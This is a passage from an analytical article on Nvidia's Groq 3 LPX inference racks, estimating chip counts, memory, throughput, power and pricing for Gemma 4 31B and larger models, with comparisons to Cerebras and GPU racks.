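Memory sets the minimum number of chips. Each chip has 0.5 GB of SRAM, and Tom's Hardware estimates that Gemma's weights fill about 62 chips at 8 bits per parameter. The chips also need room for the KV cache, which takes about 9 GB for a 100,000-token input at 16 bits per number. The "compressed" cache in the table uses 8 bits per number and stores Gemma's shared keys and values only once. StorageReview reports that LPX has 16 chips per tray, so the last column rounds up to full trays.

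| Weights | KV cache | Memory needed | Minimum chips | Chips in full trays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | None | 30.7 GB | 62 | 64 |
| 8 bits | Compressed, 3.0 GB | 33.7 GB | 68 | 80 |
| 8 bits | Full, 9.0 GB | 39.7 GB | 80 | 80 |
| 16 bits | None | 61.4 GB | 123 | 128 |
| 16 bits | Full, 9.0 GB | 70.4 GB | 141 | 144 |

Sixty-four chips hold 32 GB, which leaves only 1.3 GB after the 8-bit weights, too little even for the compressed cache. The real requirement is a bit higher than in the table, because the chips also have to store intermediate results and, if Nvidia used speculative decoding, the drafter.

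Still, 64 could be enough. Nvidia could have stored the weights in 4 bits, though that would be hard to reconcile with its statement that the test involved no loss of precision. If its "128 GB" per rack are binary gigabytes, which are 7% larger than decimal ones, the compressed cache would just about fit.

GPUs could also have held most of the cache. Nvidia describes a setup in which a GPU rack computes attention and stores the cache while LPX does the rest. If the GPUs handled attention for only Gemma's ten global layers, LPX could keep all the 8-bit weights and the local layers' cache in 31.5 GB. But Nvidia forecasts that the speed will hold for longer contexts because of SRAM "across the rack", which suggests that LPX held the whole cache.

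Each LPX rack also has 12 TB of DDR5 memory, according to Nvidia's product page, but this is probably too slow to hold a cache in active use. Reading the global layers' 8.2 GB in 291 microseconds would require 28 TB/s, more than the HBM of a Rubin GPU can deliver. Even if each pass yielded three tokens, the read would require about 9 TB/s.

The count of 64 chips is therefore probably too low for the 100,000-token test, unless GPUs helped with the decoding. It may come from the estimate that the weights need 62 chips, rounded up to four full trays. The test more likely used at least 80 chips if the weights were 8-bit, or at least 144 if they were 16-bit. Any GPUs used for prefill would be extra.

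Groq's design has long had the weakness of needing many chips. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* points out that the earlier Groq chip had only 230 MB of SRAM, so even medium-sized models needed a lot of them. Gemma's 8-bit weights alone would have filled 134 of those chips.

### Comparing LPUs with Cerebras wafers

Comparing 64 LPUs with one or two Cerebras processors by count exaggerates LPX's hardware use, because an LPU is an ordinary chip and a Cerebras processor is an entire wafer. Manufacturers normally cut a wafer into dozens of large chips. The largest chip that standard equipment can print in a single exposure is about 858 square millimeters, and one Cerebras processor has about 54 times that area.

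The table uses that limit as the maximum size of an LP30, because Nvidia doesn't list the chip's area on its product page. The Cerebras figures are the company's specifications for the CS-3.

| Hardware | SRAM | SRAM bandwidth | Silicon area | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 LP30 chips | 32 GB | 9,600 TB/s | At most 55,000 mm² | Unknown |
| 80 LP30 chips | 40 GB | 12,000 TB/s | At most 69,000 mm² | Unknown |
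| 144 LP30 chips | 72 GB | 21,600 TB/s | At most 124,000 mm² | Unknown |
| 256 LP30 chips (full rack) | 128 GB | 38,400 TB/s | At most 220,000 mm² | Unknown |
| One CS-3 | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 46,225 mm² | About 23 kW |
| Two CS-3s | 88 GB | 42,000 TB/s | 92,450 mm² | About 46 kW |

Sixty-four LPUs have less SRAM than one Cerebras CS-3 and less than half its bandwidth. With 8-bit weights and a full cache, Gemma needs either 80 LPUs or one CS-3, which have nearly the same amount of memory. With 16-bit weights, it needs 144 LPUs or two CS-3s. A single long request could therefore plausibly need one or two CS-3s.

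LPX was almost four times as fast as the runner-up. If Nvidia used only 80 chips, LPX did this with about as much SRAM as one wafer and little more than half the bandwidth, which would support the view that communication matters more than memory speed here. If Nvidia used the full rack, LPX had 2.9 times the SRAM of one wafer and up to 4.8 times the silicon, so its lead per unit of silicon could disappear.

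The comparison is also flawed because Cerebras was running a shared service, while LPX presumably had only one user. One wafer with 8-bit weights has room for only one full 100,000-token cache, so Cerebras may have spread the service over more wafers. Dividing each measured speed by the amount of hardware would therefore favor LPX.

Neither company appears to publish a price for its machine. A buyer can compare quotes, but public information isn't enough to tell which machine generates fast tokens more cheaply.

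### What happens when more users share the hardware?

Nvidia's curves from Hot Chips are more informative about throughput than the August test. They plot total tokens per second per watt against tokens per second for each user, so every point is a choice an operator could make.

According to ServeTheHome, Nvidia's curves show that total output per watt starts high on Rubin GPUs and falls steeply as each user gets more speed. Adding LPX's LPUs extends the curve to higher speeds, and the improvement reaches a factor of five at the fast end. As the LPUs take over more of the work, each user's output gets faster, but total output per watt drops. GPUs remain the most efficient choice when users can wait.

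Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, described the same division in an interview reported by 张 in *Groq CEO谈“芯片架构”*. He said GPUs with very large batches are best for anyone who only wants the lowest cost per token. GPUs need batches of hundreds to be economical, whereas LPUs need only about ten. Ross compared GPUs to 18-wheel trucks and LPUs to delivery vans for the last mile.

#### Room for about ten long sessions

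Ross's figure of ten users is close to what a full LPX rack can hold in this test's conditions. With 8-bit weights loaded, the rack has 97 GB of SRAM left, enough for ten users' full caches at 9 GB each. With 16-bit weights, it can hold seven. For 10,000-token inputs, the limits are 58 users with 8-bit weights and 40 with 16-bit weights. A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has about 20,700 GB of HBM and could hold about 2,300 of the 9 GB caches, though it would serve that many users slowly.

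Serving ten users at once could slow each one by much less than a factor of ten. If transfers between chips limit the speed, the main effect of a batch of ten is that each transfer carries ten times as much data. With the link figures from the hardware section, a transfer would take about 430 nanoseconds instead of 358, so each user would lose about 17% of the speed. With speculative decoding and five tokens to check per user, the loss would be closer to half.

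The rack would then produce between 18,000 and 29,000 tokens per second in total. This estimate is optimistic because it counts only the transfers. The closest thing to a published throughput figure for Gemma is the stage demonstration of about 11,000 tokens per second, which may have been for a single user.

A rack might be able to serve many more than ten agents. An agent doesn't use the chips while it waits for a tool, so the rack could move its cache to the DDR5 memory, which has space for about 1,300 long caches, and bring it back for the next turn. In an average TraceLab turn, LPX would spend about 0.15 of the 20 seconds decoding. SRAM with room for ten caches could therefore serve several hundred agents if moving caches in and out took no time.

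Each tray has a 400-gigabit Ethernet connection, according to StorageReview. Moving a 9 GB cache from a GPU rack over one such connection takes 0.18 seconds, longer than LPX needs to write 500 tokens. Spreading the transfer over all 16 trays would cut this to about 0.01 seconds.

Sharing the decoding between GPUs and LPUs also wastes capacity, because each has to wait for the other's results. ServeTheHome reports that Nvidia splits users into micro-batches so that the GPUs can work on one group while the LPUs work on another. This helps keep both busy, but only when there are enough users to split.

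#### Nvidia's claim of 35 times the throughput

Nvidia projects that LPX and Vera Rubin NVL72 together will deliver up to 35 times as much throughput per megawatt on models with a trillion parameters. The comparison is with the older GB200 NVL72, at 400 tokens per second for each user, according to a daily.dev summary of Nvidia's March announcement.

The improvement depends heavily on the choice of 400 tokens per second per user, which is presumably near the older rack's maximum speed, where its total output is very low. If a GPU rack could serve 1,000 users at 50 tokens per second each but only two at 400, a new system serving 70 users at 400 would have 35 times the throughput at that speed. Its total of 28,000 tokens per second would still be lower than the old rack's 50,000 at the slower setting. Part of the improvement also comes from the newer GPUs.

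凤凰网's *英伟达宣布Groq 3 LPX全面投产* (2026) reports another 35x figure from Nvidia's marketing, up to 35 times lower cost per token for Vera Rubin NVL72. Like the 30x throughput claim, this is a result for the GPU rack alone, without LPX.

The August test can't confirm any of these projections. Artificial Analysis's load test for whole machines would be more useful, but LPX doesn't appear to have a published result on it.

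### Power

Nvidia's list of posts, *Groq 3 LPX*, includes a September 2026 post on LPX's power efficiency. According to the post's title, deterministic execution makes fast generation more power-efficient.

Nvidia explained at Hot Chips that because the compiler plans every clock cycle, it can determine in advance when the chips will need more current. The rack can request that current from its power regulators ahead of time, so the voltage sags less when a demanding calculation begins. ServeTheHome reports that this reduces the sag by 60%. The software also spreads work across each chip to avoid hot spots, which would otherwise force the chip to slow down.

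These are advantages for an operator. Chips need a safety margin for voltage drops, and a smaller drop allows a smaller margin. But a steady power supply doesn't mean low energy use per token, which depends on how much power the rack draws and how many tokens it produces. Nvidia's account of the August test includes no power measurement.

If a full rack drew 100 kW, it would use 8.1 kWh in the 291 seconds it takes to generate a million tokens at 3,431 tokens per second. That electricity would cost $0.81 at 10 cents per kWh. If ten users shared the rack and it produced 18,000 tokens per second in total, the electricity for a million tokens would cost about $0.15. The real power draw could be quite different, but serving several users at once would still use less energy per token.

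### What would operators have to charge?

When Nvidia presented LPX in March 2026, it suggested that very fast tokens could sell for as much as $45 per million, according to a news summary on daily.dev. Nvidia's product page now goes further, with five price tiers:

| Tier | Price per million tokens | Model | Cached context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Qwen 3, 235 billion parameters | 32,000 tokens |
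| Medium | $3 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 128,000 tokens |
| High | $6 | GPT-MoE, 2 trillion | 128,000 tokens |
| Premium | $45 | GPT-MoE, 2 trillion | 400,000 tokens |
| Ultra | $150 | GPT-MoE, 2 trillion | 400,000 tokens |

Nvidia chose these prices for its own projections, and none of the tiers is for a model as small as Gemma. At these prices, it projects that operators who add LPX will earn ten times as much revenue per watt. Much of that gain must come from higher prices. Between the High and Premium tiers, the price of tokens from the same model rises 7.5 times, in exchange for more speed and a longer context. If customers won't pay that much more, revenue will fall short of the projection even if the hardware performs perfectly.

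Some fast services charge far less, and the fastest service for a model isn't always the most expensive. BLACKBOX AI, which sells access to AI models, says it led Artificial Analysis's July ranking for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra with 454 tokens per second. It charged $0.44 per million tokens, while Nebius, in second place at about 309 tokens per second, charged $1.20. These figures come from BLACKBOX AI's own advertisement, and the speeds are well below LPX's.

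These prices allow an estimate of an LPX rack's revenue. At the measured speed, a rack serving one user continuously would generate 12.4 million tokens per hour.

| Price per million tokens | Revenue per hour with one user |
|---|---|
| $0.44 (BLACKBOX AI) | $5 |
| $1.20 (Nebius) | $15 |
| $6 (Nvidia's High tier) | $74 |
| $45 (Nvidia's Premium tier) | $556 |
| $150 (Nvidia's Ultra tier) | $1,853 |

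At $0.44, electricity for the hypothetical 100 kW rack would cost more than the rack earned. At $1.20, the rack would bring in about $130,000 a year in revenue, which is very unlikely to pay for 256 advanced chips and the rest of the rack. An operator would probably have to both charge much more and serve many users at once, and would need to do at least one of these.

A high price could still be worth paying for some customers. In the earlier coding task with 25,000 output tokens, LPX finished in 207 seconds and an ordinary service in 617. At $45 per million tokens, the output would cost about $1.13. If a programmer who costs $60 an hour is waiting for the result, the 410 seconds saved are worth almost $7. But LPX finished only 22 seconds ahead of the runner-up, and those seconds are worth 37 cents. Customers should therefore be willing to pay a lot more for LPX than for an ordinary service,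 but only a little more than for its nearest rival. The time saved may be worth nothing if nobody is waiting for the result.

Ross expects operators to divide their customers in a similar way. GPUs would generate all the tokens for customers who care most about cost, paying professionals would get GPUs and LPUs together, and LPUs would do all of the decoding only in extreme cases. Nvidia promotes LPX hardest for coding. Even for data centers where much of the work is coding, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has suggested giving LPX about a quarter of the space, which would leave most of it for GPUs.

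## Would the speed hold for much larger models?

Much larger models would probably run slower than the 3,431 tokens per second that Gemma 4 31B reached, but nobody has published a measurement that would settle the question. Gemma fits into one LPX rack, while a model with 2 trillion parameters would need 8 to 16 racks or a lot of help from GPUs. Nvidia's best-known projection for a model of that size assumes about 400 tokens per second for each user, less than an eighth of the Gemma speed.

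In its August post, Nvidia nevertheless says the technologies behind the Gemma result "unlock the ability" of its platform to serve models with more than 2 trillion parameters at high speed. Pixel Magazine was more cautious the day after the announcement, naming cost and scaling to "serious" models as two open questions.

### How many racks would a large model need?

The leading open models are dozens of times larger than Gemma. Nvidia lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters and Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion. The table shows how many LPX racks it would take to hold the weights in SRAM, at 128 GB per rack and with no room left for a KV cache.

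| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Racks | Weights at 8 bits | Racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 15 GB | 1 | 31 GB | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 7 | 1,600 GB | 13 |
| Model in Nvidia's projections | 2 trillion | 1,000 GB | 8 | 2,000 GB | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 11 | 2,800 GB | 22 |

Eight racks contain 2,048 chips and sixteen contain 4,096. A single Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 72 GPUs with 288 GB of memory each, enough to hold ten copies of the 2-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits.

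Models of this size are usually mixtures of experts. Each layer has many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. This greatly reduces the weights read and the arithmetic done per token, but all the experts must stay in memory because the router might pick any of them for the next token.

#### Could a group of racks still be fast?

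Reading the weights wouldn't be the problem, because only a small number of parameters are active for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B uses about 5 billion of its 120 billion parameters per token. A 2-trillion-parameter model with the same proportion would use about 83 billion, or 42 GB at 4 bits. If eight racks each held an eighth of the layers, and each rack spread the reading evenly over its chips, reading those weights would take about a microsecond in total.

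Nvidia mentioned this kind of division by layers in its March introduction to LPX as a way to fit larger models. A token would go through the first group of layers in one rack, then move to the next rack, and so on.

Suppose the model has 80 layers and LPX takes 4.9 microseconds per token for each, the average for Gemma's layers. Suppose also that each of the eight moves between racks, including the return to the first, takes 5 microseconds. Each token would then take about 430 microseconds, for a speed of 2,300 tokens per second. If picking the experts and getting data to them doubled the time per layer, the speed would fall to about 1,200 tokens per second.

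The layer count and the delays are invented, so these speeds only suggest that size alone doesn't rule out a thousand tokens per second or more. The expense is a bigger obstacle, because with one user, seven of the eight racks would be idle at any moment.

The experts also make compilation harder, because the compiler has to schedule every clock cycle before the model runs. The number of experts the router will select in each layer is known in advance, but not which ones. ServeTheHome reports from Hot Chips that Nvidia has to fit such "dynamic workloads" into a static schedule.

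One solution would be to cut every expert into slices and put a slice of each on every chip in the group. All the chips would then do the same amount of work whichever experts the router picked, and only the memory addresses would change. The alternative is to keep each expert on one chip or a few. That needs less communication, but the schedule has to allow for several of the chosen experts being on the same chip or chips. Nvidia doesn't explain in its August post which method it uses. Gemma 4 31B has no experts, so the test doesn't show how well either method works.

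### Three ways to combine LPX with GPUs

Nvidia doesn't expect most operators to hold a huge model in LPX alone. Dion Harris, a senior director at the company, described LPX as a way to use suitable processors for different parts of the work, and said it doesn't replace GPUs, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达高管称Groq机架已全面量产 AI推理“低延迟”大战升温* (2026). Nvidia's August post lists three arrangements:

| Arrangement | LPX stores | What crosses between the racks | How often |
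|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs do prefill, LPX does decode | The whole model and the KV cache | The KV cache | Once per turn |
| GPUs do attention, LPX does the feed-forward layers | The feed-forward weights, including the experts | The token's intermediate results | In every full-attention layer, for every pass |
| LPX drafts, GPUs check | A small draft model and its own KV cache | Proposed tokens and corrections | Once per group of proposed tokens |

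Software called Dynamo sends each request to suitable machines, moves the data between them and is designed to keep urgent requests out of long queues.

To see the differences, suppose a large model is fixing the sign-up form from the first example. It has just written "return" and is about to write "False".

#### GPUs do prefill and LPX does all of decode

The GPUs have already processed the programmer's request and the source file, and have sent the KV cache to LPX. The token "return" enters LPX as a list of numbers. In each layer, LPX compares it with the cached tokens, runs the result through the feed-forward weights and passes the output on. After the last layer, LPX produces "False" and can start on the next token without contacting the GPUs.

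The link between the racks therefore delays the first token but doesn't affect the output speed. This is the only one of the three arrangements in which a large model could plausibly get close to the Gemma speed, and the one that needs 8 to 16 racks for 2 trillion parameters.

Each LPX rack has 12 TB of slower DDR5 memory, which could hold the weights. But even 1,000 passes per second would require reading 42 GB of active weights every millisecond, or 42 TB/s, nearly twice the HBM bandwidth of a Rubin GPU. The DDR5 is probably more useful for storing models that aren't in use.

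#### GPUs do attention and LPX does the feed-forward layers

Here the GPUs and LPX pass "return" back and forth. In the first layer, the GPUs compare it with the cached tokens, which stay in GPU memory. They send the result to LPX, where the router picks a few experts. LPX runs the result through those experts and sends the output back to the GPUs for the second layer. The model produces "False" only after "return" has been through every layer this way.

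Each crossing carries little data. A list of 8,000 numbers at two bytes each is 16 kilobytes, while a long KV cache takes up gigabytes. This arrangement is slow because it needs so many crossings, 120 per token for a model with 60 layers. If each crossing took 5 microseconds (an invented figure), the crossings alone would take 600 microseconds and limit the speed to about 1,700 passes per second. To match the Gemma speed at one token per pass, each crossing would have to take less than 2.4 microseconds, even if all the calculations were instant.

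A model's design can reduce the number of crossings. Nvidia specifies one exchange, or two crossings, per full-attention layer, so LPX can presumably handle layers with a short attention window by itself. In a model with Gemma's pattern, only 10 of 60 layers use full attention. That would cut the crossings from 120 to 20 and their total time from 600 to 100 microseconds. Speculative decoding would also help, since each crossing could carry several tokens.

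Another delay comes from the difference in timing between the two kinds of chip. All the LPUs follow a single schedule, but a GPU's results don't arrive at an exactly predictable moment. ServeTheHome reports that Nvidia connects the GPUs and LPUs through an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure for a particular job. The FPGA presumably has to hold the GPUs' results until the LPUs' schedule has a place for them, so LPX could lose some of the time it saves through precise scheduling.

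Nvidia says on its product page that the high-speed connection reduces latency "to near zero", but gives no figure. A few microseconds would count as near zero for most networks, but with 120 crossings per token, it would still seriously limit speed. Working on several groups of users in turn keeps the GPUs and LPUs busy during the wait, but doesn't reduce the delay for any one token.

This arrangement also saves a limited amount of LPX hardware, because it moves only the KV cache and the attention weights to the GPUs, and the experts normally account for most of the parameters in a very large mixture-of-experts model. If LPX has to keep all the experts in SRAM, a 2-trillion-parameter model still needs nearly 8 racks at 4 bits per parameter.

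#### LPX drafts and the GPUs check

In the third arrangement, the large model runs entirely on GPUs, while LPX runs a much smaller model that proposes tokens. After "return", LPX might quickly propose " False", a line break and the start of the next function. It sends these tokens to the GPUs, which check them and send back the position of any error. LPX continues from there.

Only the proposed tokens and the corrections cross the link, at a few bytes per token. Each rack keeps the KV cache for its own model, so the small model also has to process the long input, which adds work at the start of a turn.

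Suppose the GPUs need 10 milliseconds for a pass through the large model, LPX proposes eight tokens at a time, and each pass yields five tokens on average. At 3,431 tokens per second, drafting takes 2.3 milliseconds. A full cycle then takes 12.3 milliseconds, so the user gets about 400 tokens per second, roughly double the 190 they would get with a drafter that wrote only 500 tokens per second. Even a drafter that took no time would raise the speed only to 500, because the GPUs would still need 10 milliseconds for every five tokens.

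A speed like the one Artificial Analysis measured would therefore be the speed at which tokens are proposed, and the user would get far fewer per second. To give the user 3,431 tokens per second, these GPUs would have to accept at least 34 tokens per pass, while common drafters achieved about three on code in Nvidia's GPU tests.

This arrangement is still attractive to operators because one LPX rack would be enough for the drafter, however large the main model is. It also avoids the constant exchanges between the racks within each pass.

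### Nvidia's projections for 2 trillion parameters

Nvidia's August post includes a performance chart for "GPT-OSS 2T" on Vera Rubin NVL72 and LPX. GPT-OSS 2T is a version of gpt-oss-120B that Nvidia scaled up to about 17 times the size for the projection, and programmers can't use it. Nvidia labels the chart a projection, but readers could easily mistake it for another test result because it appears in the same post as the Gemma measurement.

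The claim of "up to 35x" higher throughput per megawatt is also a projection, and Nvidia warns on its product page that the performance is "subject to change". The comparison is with the older GB200 rack at about 400 tokens per second per user. The model is a mixture of experts with 2 trillion parameters, and the input is 400,000 tokens long, according to Nvidia's March post.

The input is four times as long as in the Gemma test, so 400 tokens per second is a more ambitious target than it sounds. It may not be the maximum, since Nvidia wrote "roughly 400" tokens per second "and beyond", and in the same post looked forward to speeds approaching 1,000. But if Nvidia expected a model of this size to run anywhere near 3,431 tokens per second, it would have had good reason to say so.

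It is hard to tell how much of the 35x comes from LPX, because the comparison also changes the GPUs. Nvidia projects up to 5 times the GB200 rack's revenue per megawatt from Vera Rubin alone and up to 10 times with LPX added, so by that measure LPX contributes a factor of two. The GPUs can also produce very large ratios without any LPX hardware. Nvidia measured one of 30x against the GB300 rack.

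The projections also seem to rely on a different arrangement from the Gemma test. According to Nvidia's product page, GPUs and LPUs jointly compute "every layer" for every output token, which describes the split between attention and feed-forward layers. Gemma probably ran its whole decode stage on LPX. If so, the test supports Nvidia's claims about the LPUs and their compiler, but it didn't involve the bridge to the GPUs or the repeated exchanges between the racks, which a 2-trillion-parameter model would depend on.

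### Has anyone measured LPX on a larger model since August?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement for much larger models. When Nvidia announced full production, it wrote that more models and more performance in combination with Vera Rubin NVL72 "are coming". Two weeks later, on 8 September, Peddie still described the combination as planned. No title in Nvidia's list of LPX posts up to mid-November announces a result for a larger model.

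#### MLPerf Endpoints

The best opportunity so far was version 1.0 of the MLPerf Endpoints benchmark, whose results came out in November. MLCommons (2026), the industry consortium that organizes it, tests models through the same kind of interface that customers use and varies the number of simultaneous requests. The workload is coding sessions and office workflows. In the longer sessions, the median context grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th, according to Nvidia (2026). The benchmark also compares the model's tool calls with reference answers, and a separate test checks whether the model can still solve software tasks.

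LPX seems well suited to this benchmark, but Nvidia doesn't appear to have entered it. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, mentions only GPU racks when describing the company's first submission to the benchmark. Nvidia does file its technical post on the results under the topic "Groq 3 LPX", which could wrongly suggest that LPX was part of the submission.

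The GPU results give an idea of what LPX would have to beat. The table shows the two Kimi K3 runs that Nvidia compares. The Vera Rubin result is provisional because MLCommons hadn't yet verified it.

| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs used | 32 | 48 |
| Simultaneous requests | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second for each user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Total tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
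| Power | 101 kW | 60 kW |
| Total tokens per second per kW | 410 | 37 |
| Wait for the first token (90% of requests were faster) | 4.7 s | 2.3 s |

Less than half a rack of Rubin GPUs served Kimi K3 to 1,024 users at about the speed of today's ordinary services. Just storing the same model at 4 bits would take eleven LPX racks. LPX could not compete on throughput here, and Nvidia doesn't claim it would.

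The GPUs serve each user faster when there are fewer users, though not dramatically. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports 160.9 tokens per second for each user with five requests at once, and 31.9 with 1,536. The paper doesn't name the model. Nvidia calls the benchmark's speed for each user "end-to-end", so it probably includes the wait for the first token, which the August figure for LPX excludes.

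Nvidia may have left LPX out because the software for running LPUs and GPUs together wasn't ready, because the results were disappointing, or because it had few racks to spare from customer orders. MLCommons accepts new results on a rolling basis, so Nvidia can still add LPX.

#### Nebius and Groq

A live service would let outsiders measure LPX without Nvidia's involvement. Harris said in August that Nebius would install the racks with Vera Rubin hardware and start running them later in 2026. StorageReview says developers should be able to use LPX through Nebius's existing interface without rewriting their software.

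On the day of Nvidia's announcement, Groq said it would install LPX and Vera Rubin NVL72 systems supplied by Dell. It referred to "when" the capacity comes online but gave no date. Nothing in Groq's announcement supports Hart's description of Groq's cloud in October as already "LPX-powered".

Neither company appears to have opened an LPX service by early December. Groq repeated Nvidia's figures for Gemma in its announcement and added none of its own. If the services offer only models of Gemma's size when they open, the combination with GPUs is probably not ready or not yet economical.

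### How fast do competitors run large models?

OpenAI promises 750 tokens per second for its "Ultrafast" mode, which runs on Cerebras hardware, according to 凤凰网. Hart identifies the model as GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the most relevant comparison for LPX because it is a leading model in commercial use. The 750 figure is the seller's promise, though, and its conditions, such as input length, are unclear.

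Other published speeds for large models are lower still:

| System | Model | Tokens per second for each user | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL72, 1,024 requests | Kimi K3 | 50 | Provisional measurement |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, 5 requests | Not named | 161 | Measurement |
| GPUs running vLLM software | MiniMax M3 | Up to 376 | Developers' own measurement |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 with LPX | 2-trillion-parameter mixture of experts | About 400 | Nvidia's projection |
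| Cerebras | GPT-5.6 Sol | 750 | OpenAI's promise |

The MiniMax result comes from vLLM (2026), which ran its software on the AgentX benchmark of coding sessions. The result suggests that GPUs alone can already come close to 400 tokens per second on some large open models. The 2-trillion-parameter model in Nvidia's projection may be much larger than MiniMax M3, and its input is very long, so LPX could still speed it up a lot. But an operator with a somewhat smaller model may not need LPX to reach that speed.

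Cerebras has the same basic problem as Nvidia, since it also relies on SRAM. One CS-3 has 44 GB of SRAM, so a 2-trillion-parameter model would take 23 of them at 4 bits and 46 at 8 bits. The size of GPT-5.6 Sol isn't public, but the model is very unlikely to fit on one wafer. If OpenAI's service performs as promised, that would be good evidence that a machine of this kind can run a leading model several times faster than ordinary services.

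It also suggests how much slower a large model might run. Artificial Analysis measured Cerebras at 1,851 tokens per second on Gemma, probably with a 10,000-token input, so 750 is about 40% of that speed. If LPX slowed down by the same proportion, it would run a model like GPT-5.6 Sol at nearly 1,400 tokens per second. This estimate is crude because it compares a measurement with a promise and assumes that Nvidia would hold the whole model in SRAM, as Cerebras may do. It falls within the range of 1,200 to 2,300 from the eight-rack example. With GPUs handling attention or the final check, several hundred tokens per second seems more realistic.

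Cerebras may end up with a similar combination of chips, because AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, announced earlier in 2026 that it would integrate its rack systems with Cerebras's processors. How the two combinations compare would then depend on how well the GPUs are connected to the fast chips in each, which nobody has measured for either.

Kimi K3 would be a good model for the first test. Nvidia already has GPU results for it, its weights are far too large for a single LPX rack, and it is close in size to the model in Nvidia's projections. Running it on Vera Rubin NVL72 with and without LPX, with the same input length and number of users, would show how much speed LPX adds.
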